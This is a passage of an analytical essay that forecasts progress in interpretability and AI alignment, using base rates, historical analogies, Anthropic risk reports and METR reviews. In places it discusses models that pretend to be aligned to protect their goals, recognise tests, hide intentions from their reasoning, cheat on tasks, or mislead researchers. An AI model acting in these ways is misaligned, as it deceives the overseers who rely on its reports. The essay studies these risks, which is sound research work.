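The strongest challenge so far is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining how the largest model chose a single token might therefore mean accounting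 for 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear label.

### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists have also faced the question of whether clear labels amount to an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the common belief that neuroscience mainly needs more data. They applied the field's standard methods to a chip that engineers already understood, the one in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every wire while the chip ran one of three video games.

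An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several apparent types, though the chip physically contains only one. Jonas and Kording then disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from running. Each of the other 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

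Jonas and Kording could see what the methods missed because electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in its registers, and goes on to the next. The methods found real structure in the data but did not recover this organization, even though Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could change anything in the chip.

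The experiment is evidence against treating a list of labeled neurons as a full explanation of a network. Every transistor has an even clearer job than Cammarata's neurons, since it is just a switch, but knowing what each one does doesn't explain the chip. A neuron's job is more informative, though, because people can recognize "Texas" as a step in an argument, whereas an open switch could be part of almost any computation.

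Interpretability researchers can also write thousands of prompts that differ in just one respect, because a language model accepts any text. Jonas and Kording had only the games to work with, and they thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers have also begun to follow the paper's main recommendation, which was to test methods on systems whose workings are known. These systems include models with planted goals and networks with random weights, on which some common scores for sparse autoencoders look better than they should.

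### Four comparisons

Neuroscience, genome sequencing, protein structure prediction and the reverse-engineering of software each resemble interpretability in some respects.

| Feature | Neuroscience | Genome sequencing | Protein structure prediction | Reverse-engineering software | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers record every part? | No | Yes, after long work | Mostly, for the final shape | Yes | Yes, from the start |
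| Can they change any part? | Rarely | Increasingly | Yes, by mutation | Yes | Yes |
| Does the object stay the same? | Largely | Largely | Largely | Until the next version | New models replace it every few months |
| Is there an agreed right answer? | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only for planted problems |

Neuroscience has the aim most similar to that of interpretability, since it also tries to explain how a large number of simple units produce intelligent behavior. Amodei recommends interpretability to neuroscientists because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks. This should speed up the work, and it removes one possible cause of failure. But the microprocessor experiment suggests that neuroscience has lacked concepts as well as data. Over the past decade, neuroscience has produced good maps and tools but few good explanations, and the same may be true of interpretability.

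The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and announced completion in 2003, two years early. Its goal was to sequence about three billion letters, so researchers could count how many were left. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of the finished sequence, which is the model's weights. They still have to work out what the parts do, as biologists are still doing with the genome. Genome sequencing is therefore a fair comparison for labeling every neuron in one model, which AI agents could do steadily and ever more cheaply, but a poor one for explaining the model.

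CASP's blind tests and an archive of measured structures helped protein structure prediction advance. The scores for neuron descriptions are a step toward similar tests, but researchers have no comparable archive of correct explanations for whole behaviors. They could build one from models with planted problems, although a program that did well on those might fail on problems that arise naturally. Even a program that succeeded on both might, like AlphaFold 2, produce accurate results without giving people a better understanding of how they arise. For example, a system that translates activations into accurate text would be an excellent detector but could leave people no better able to explain the network.

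The field has compared its work to reverse-engineering software. A compiled program keeps the logic that a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be no short readable version to recover. The comparison still suggests a good test, which is to run the reconstruction and see whether it behaves like the original. Sparse autoencoders did badly on this test in 2024. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

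None of the four has an object of study that changes as quickly as neural networks do. A biologist can study the roundworm *C. elegans* for ten years without the species changing much, but the 30 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Some knowledge carries over to newer models. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

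### Twelve years on two clocks

Davidson's base-rate formula can be used to estimate the chance of reaching a full account of neural networks. If the count starts in 2014, the field has gone twelve years without success. Assuming a 1 in 100 chance in the first year, the formula, applied to calendar years, gives 10/(12 + 10 + 99), or about 8%, for the next ten years. Counting from 2021, when Anthropic began working on language models, raises this only to 9%.

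An effort clock requires an estimate of how much research has grown. Davidson's preferred version counts percentage increases in total effort, so it requires only the growth rate, not a head count. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) called mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies internal mechanisms, a small field that was growing quite quickly. The 11% a year that Davidson assumed for AI research as a whole is probably too low for a field that started from almost nothing. An invented rate of 40% a year illustrates how much the choice matters.

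The starting chance also has to be converted from years to trials. An ordinary research field growing by 4.3% a year has about 4.2 of these trials a year, so a chance of 1 in 100 for the first year becomes about 1 in 420 for the first trial. At 11% growth, interpretability has had 314 trials since its first year and will have 128 more by 2036, which gives 128/(314 + 128 + 419), or 15%. At 40% growth, it has had 496 trials and will have 340 more.

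| What counts as one trial | Growth in yearly effort | Chance of a full account by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | Not needed | 8% |
| A 1% increase in total effort | 11% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in total effort | 40% | 27% |
| As much work as the field did in its first year | 40% | 94% |

Davidson rejects the version in the last row. The estimates in the other three rows still differ by a factor of more than three. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, they fall to 3%, 7.5% and 16%. AI agents could raise these estimates, since they already write and test the neuron descriptions. If total effort grew a thousandfold in ten years, the estimate in the third row would rise from 27% to 43%.

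The two teams' changes of direction point to the lower end of this range, because much of the field's growth may now go into detection and partial readings. The formula is also less suited to those goals, since researchers can measure how often a detector works and track its progress directly.

A forecaster also has to say which network the account must explain. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an image network that the field's pioneers studied, and retrained it. Cammarata describes the result as the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood. If other specialists agree, someone could claim success for a small image network within a few years. The figures in the table are more appropriate for a leading language model, and the leading model in 2036 will be one that nobody has built yet.

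## AI alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This resembles an engineering milestone, since the system must perform to a standard, but engineers may be unable to build such a system, or to tell whether they have, until somebody explains how training gives a neural network its goals. Forecasts for alignment depend heavily on whether that explanation has to come first.

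### From the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Olah wanted people to spread their probability over the whole range instead of choosing one mark. The idea came from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios that Anthropic considered plausible. In the first, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment. In the second, alignment takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the third, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

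*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, tries to quantify the marks by estimating the work behind each comparison. Its author got the estimates from AI chatbots, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

| Mark | Estimated effort, in person-years | What would suggest that alignment belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 15,000–30,000 on safety, over two centuries | Developers can train away the problems their tests find, and the fixes still work in more capable models |
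| Apollo | About 3.5 million, including earlier rocketry | Models hide problems from ordinary tests, but large research programs find and fix them |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, without a solution | More money and people bring no progress, because a basic idea is missing |

People have put less work into P versus NP than into making boilers safe. P versus NP is further along the range because few people can work on it usefully and nobody knows how to get a proof by spending more money. If AI settles the question soon, as some traders expect, that would be weak evidence about alignment, because a computer can check a proof.

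The essay's author estimates that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001, with 10,000 as a middle figure, and guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. If later work is as productive as earlier work, alignment would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years in total, which is more than boiler safety took and far less than Apollo.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is more useful on what should change someone's estimate within the range. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". He expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behavior they could easily detect. But he thought Apollo-level difficulty was still quite possible, because the conditions he expected to make alignment hard had not yet arrived.

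One of those conditions is a model whose work people can't check. In late 2025 reviewers could still read and judge a model's work. Another condition is long training on tasks such as running a business, which rewards a model for gaining money and influence. Hubinger fears that such training will produce systems that pretend to be aligned in order to protect their goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 5% to 10% to a different danger, that a model would become misaligned just from learning to predict text. By late 2025 much larger models had not shown this problem, and he cut his estimate for it to between 1% and 5%. He still considered the danger from long training the most worrying, because developers had done too little of that training to test it.

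Some later evidence suggests that alignment is toward the harder end of the range. Hubinger noted that misaligned models had been easy to catch, partly because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. That reasoning has since become a less reliable guide, and models have become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Forecasters should therefore adjust their forecast only slightly after a clean test result, and more when a known problem recurs in each new model despite serious efforts to remove it.

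### Soares's case for a science of minds

Nate Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) argues that alignment needs the theory of thought that early AI researchers looked for and their successors gave up on. Soares thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds.

He gives three reasons to expect trouble. The first is that whatever helps people direct an AI also helps them make it more capable, probably sooner. Someone who works out how a messy network operates will find ways to make it faster and more accurate before learning how to direct it.

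The second is that regulators can't tell real solutions from false ones. One company may report that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third that it will have AI systems watch each other. Without a theory, an official has no good way to choose among them. Soares also says that with real understanding, several teams would be able to write, by hand, small programs that do things only trained networks could do before, and to predict a network's odd failures. This would make a good resolution criterion for an advance in understanding, because it tests what people can do with their explanation.

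The third reason is that the theory has to work on the first serious attempt. Soares compares testing an AI to making a man named Bob the pretend dictator of a town before giving him the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A theory of Bob's mind might predict that, but it would be new and untested. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but would still give wrong predictions for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light.

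A commenter on Soares's essay cited the Wright brothers, who discovered from their gliders that much of the published data on wings was wrong, took their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to practice on. On this account, they got the science by building the machine. Soares's defenders answer that the Wrights understood their gliders far better than anyone understands a language model. They compare current AI research to ancient medicine, which had useful treatments but few explanations. Both points seem right to me as history, but only the second is about how well anyone understands AI now.

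### The case for careful engineering

The opposite argument starts from the history of deep learning. In the 1980s many researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and optimization. Programs learned to recognize objects well only after researchers had large collections of labeled pictures, shared benchmarks and much more computing power. Researchers still have no settled explanation for why some standard parts of these networks help. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* concludes that people will align such systems the way they built them, by experiment and intuition instead of sophisticated theory.

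Drexler agrees, calling alignment an engineering task by nature because it aims to make something rather than to understand something that already exists. Engineers reached space, and went from vacuum tubes to microchips, by improving and combining many components. He thinks it would have been a mistake to ask which component solved the hard part.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared alignment with aircraft safety in May 2024. He imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine existed. People later did so through decades of careful refinement rather than by finding a simple recipe. LeCun also said that no one had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That claim now looks wrong, but the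 comparison doesn't depend on it.

Aircraft designers, though, had a science of aerodynamics, and they could investigate each crash and change the next aircraft. A reply to Hubinger posted with *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* claims that AI developers can also fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders have. This is true of the failures so far, but Soares's third obstacle concerns a failure that leaves nobody able to make corrections.

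*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies that worry to the easy end of Olah's range. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam pumps had not needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. An easy problem can still be fatal if the first attempt has to succeed. Some readers objected that having only one attempt makes a problem harder, so it no longer belongs at the steam-engine mark. The disagreement arises partly because Olah's marks could measure either the total work required or the kind of work.

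### What would count as solved?

A claim that a model will never seriously betray its users covers every situation the model might encounter, so tests can refute it but never prove it. In Drexler's terms, this makes it more like a physical theory than a design.

Engineers usually avoid the difficulty by settling for a low failure rate. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure. By Laplace's rule, the chance of failure in the next case is 1 in 10,002, or about a hundred failures in a million uses. This estimate assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. That assumption can fail if the model recognizes tests or is used in a situation unlike any of them.

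People therefore disagree about what should count as "solved" in a forecast. Hubinger can call most models of 2025 well aligned, while Soares, possibly looking at the same models, complains that laboratories use the word for superficial good behavior. A forecaster could require a pass mark on agreed tests, a long period without serious incidents, a favorable vote by specialists, or the demonstration of understanding that Soares wants. Models might pass the tests years before anyone can demonstrate that understanding.

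Anthropic's division of its research fits a mixed answer. It uses "alignment capabilities" for developing new methods of training models to behave well, which is mostly engineering. It uses "alignment science" for finding out whether those methods worked and whether they will keep working in more capable models, which requires at least some of the explanation that Soares wants. The mixed answer seems the most reasonable, although nobody knows how much explanation is enough.

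### Three readings, three forecasts

If alignment is an engineering problem, a forecaster can estimate how much work remains. If the essay's middle figures are right and total effort grows by a hypothetical 25% a year, it reaches 50,000 person-years in about seven years and 100,000 in about ten. At 50% a year, the work would take four to six years. The essay's author doesn't expect the field to finish in time, and recommends more than doubling its growth rate.

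If alignment is treated as a scientific problem, person-years are a poor guide, because ten times as many people may pursue ideas that don't work. Counting from 2001, Davidson's formula gives about a 7% chance of success in the next ten years if the chance in the first year is assumed to be 1 in 100, and 3% if it is assumed to be 1 in 300.

Treating alignment as a mixture of engineering and science can mean two things, which lead to very different forecasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineering has a 70% chance of success within ten years and the science has a 7% chance. Someone who is unsure whether alignment is an engineering problem or a scientific one, and gives the two equal weight, should forecast about 39%. Someone who thinks alignment needs both should forecast about 5%, if the two are independent. Much of the disagreement among forecasters could therefore come from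 how they classify the problem, even if they agree about the research.

### Uncertain communities and confused ones

Earlier inventions may help show which problems are close to a solution. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2022) found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until something did. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to fail completely, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Disagreement among alignment researchers is therefore not evidence that success is far off.

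But Korzekwa distinguishes uncertainty from a lack of understanding. The researchers in his cases mostly knew what they didn't know. Experts argued about whether penicillin was stable and whether it would work as a treatment, but agreed that the mold produced something that killed bacteria. In a later discussion, he said that important advances have come from communities that were uncertain, but not from ones that were confused.

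By that standard, alignment looks confused in places. Its researchers disagree even about the outline of the problem, such as whether it resembles boiler safety or P versus NP. Those working on particular faults, such as models that cheat on their tasks, seem to face uncertainty more like that of the laser builders.

The pattern is too weak to support much of a forecast. Korzekwa thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns in his essay was mostly wrong. His cases came from a search for sudden jumps in technology and favored inventions with clear measures of progress, so they leave out technologies that improved gradually, as computers did. Flight may be a counterexample. Experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the Wrights flew, and Korzekwa accepted that people then may have been confused, not just uncertain. A community's confusion is also hard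 to judge afterwards, because success makes the people who achieved it look as if they had understood the problem.

### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI set the best-known target date for solving alignment in July 2023, when it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI called the goal ambitious and did not guarantee success. It said success would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

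Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its work into other groups. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. LeCun made his remark about aircraft in response to Leike's departure.

The deadline is July 2027, so the aim has not formally failed. It almost certainly will by OpenAI's own rule, because neither community is close to being convinced. Davidson's formula gives roughly a half-percent chance of success in the remaining seven months. The episode is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is than it seems, because the team did not get the four years the plan assumed. The fusion planners of 1976 could say something similar, since their funding never came. Anyone who treated the announcement as a forecast in 2023 needed to estimate how long the company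 would support the team as well as how fast the team would work.

Few researchers have offered a date since, and they tend to forecast difficulty or disaster instead. The steam-engine essay, for instance, gives a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction even if alignment is easy and its methods carry over to superintelligence. Nobody can score such a figure the way they can score a date.

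### Low risk, for a temporary reason

Laboratories publish ratings of present risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

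Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on a chain of claims, among them that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

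Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

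The reason for the risk rating matters more to a forecaster than the rating itself. If risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they become more capable, even if alignment research gets no worse. A series of "low" ratings would then be weak evidence of progress toward alignment. It would be stronger evidence if outside reviewers began to attribute the low risk to the models' training.

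### Can AI do the research?

OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research continued after the team behind it was disbanded. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude's share took no time and people did the other 74% at their old pace, one task after another, the work would go about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

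Outsiders can't easily test such estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

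The 26% also covers work on making models more capable. Whether AI can speed up alignment research to the same degree depends on whether people can check the results. Forecasters disagree over the same question when judging what AI's success in mathematics means for other fields. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates research that people can test by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual research, where neither helps much. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, and that companies will learn to automate it about as well as they automate biology or computer science, provided the AI isn't deliberately misleading them. He is less hopeful about automating the part that resembles philosophy.

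A critic replied with an example from biology. Some sources say that the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals in about one millisecond, others in about ten. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the critic, the shorter figure measures how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between two neurons, not how fast cells take it up. Somebody has to think of this explanation before an experiment can settle whether it is right, so even ordinary science depends on ideas that don't come from data alone.

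Carlsmith could accept this, since biologists can test the idea once somebody has it. The critic's second point is harder to answer. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but nobody can check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same is true when an AI looks for better ways to train models, and companies have strong reasons to solve the problem there. But an idea overlooked in a training method makes the model perform somewhat worse, and a rival may find it later, while one overlooked in a safety argument may stay hidden until the model fails. The critic's point therefore probably matters more in alignment than in the fields Carlsmith compares it with.

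Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives reasons not to rely on it. People will probably still have to do much of the research when the hard problems arrive. They must also align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of those problems. If companies are racing, the automated researcher may not have enough time to finish.

### A deadline that most problems lacked

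Most of the historical cases had no binding deadline. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition ten years after its target date. The Nixon-era effort to conquer cancer by 1976 failed, but research continued. A base rate drawn from such cases counts a late success as a success. An alignment solution that arrives after an uncontrollable system could be worthless, so the median date for a solution matters less than the chance of finding one early.

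The simplest way to include the deadline is to treat the two events as a race. Let *a* be the yearly chance that researchers solve alignment, and *c* the yearly chance that somebody builds a system too capable to control without a solution. If both chances are small, steady and independent, the probability that alignment comes first is

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

With invented values of 5% for *a* and 15% for *c*, *P* is 25%. Doubling both leaves *P* unchanged, so AI that speeds up all research equally wouldn't raise it. Halving *c* alone raises *P* to 40%. If Soares is right that AI will help with capabilities first, *c* will grow before *a* does, and *P* will fall.

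In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes to act on *c*. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, much of the earlier work hardly counts as failed attempts. Excluding it changes the base rate little, since starting the count in 2022 instead of 2001 raises the ten-year chance from about 7% to 9%. Slowing down would help more if the extra time went to studying models capable enough to show the real problems.

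In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A single base rate leaves out the developers' choices. To account for them, a forecaster can estimate the risk separately for if companies slow down and if they don't, much as the 1976 fusion plan gave a date for each budget, and then estimate how likely companies are to slow down.
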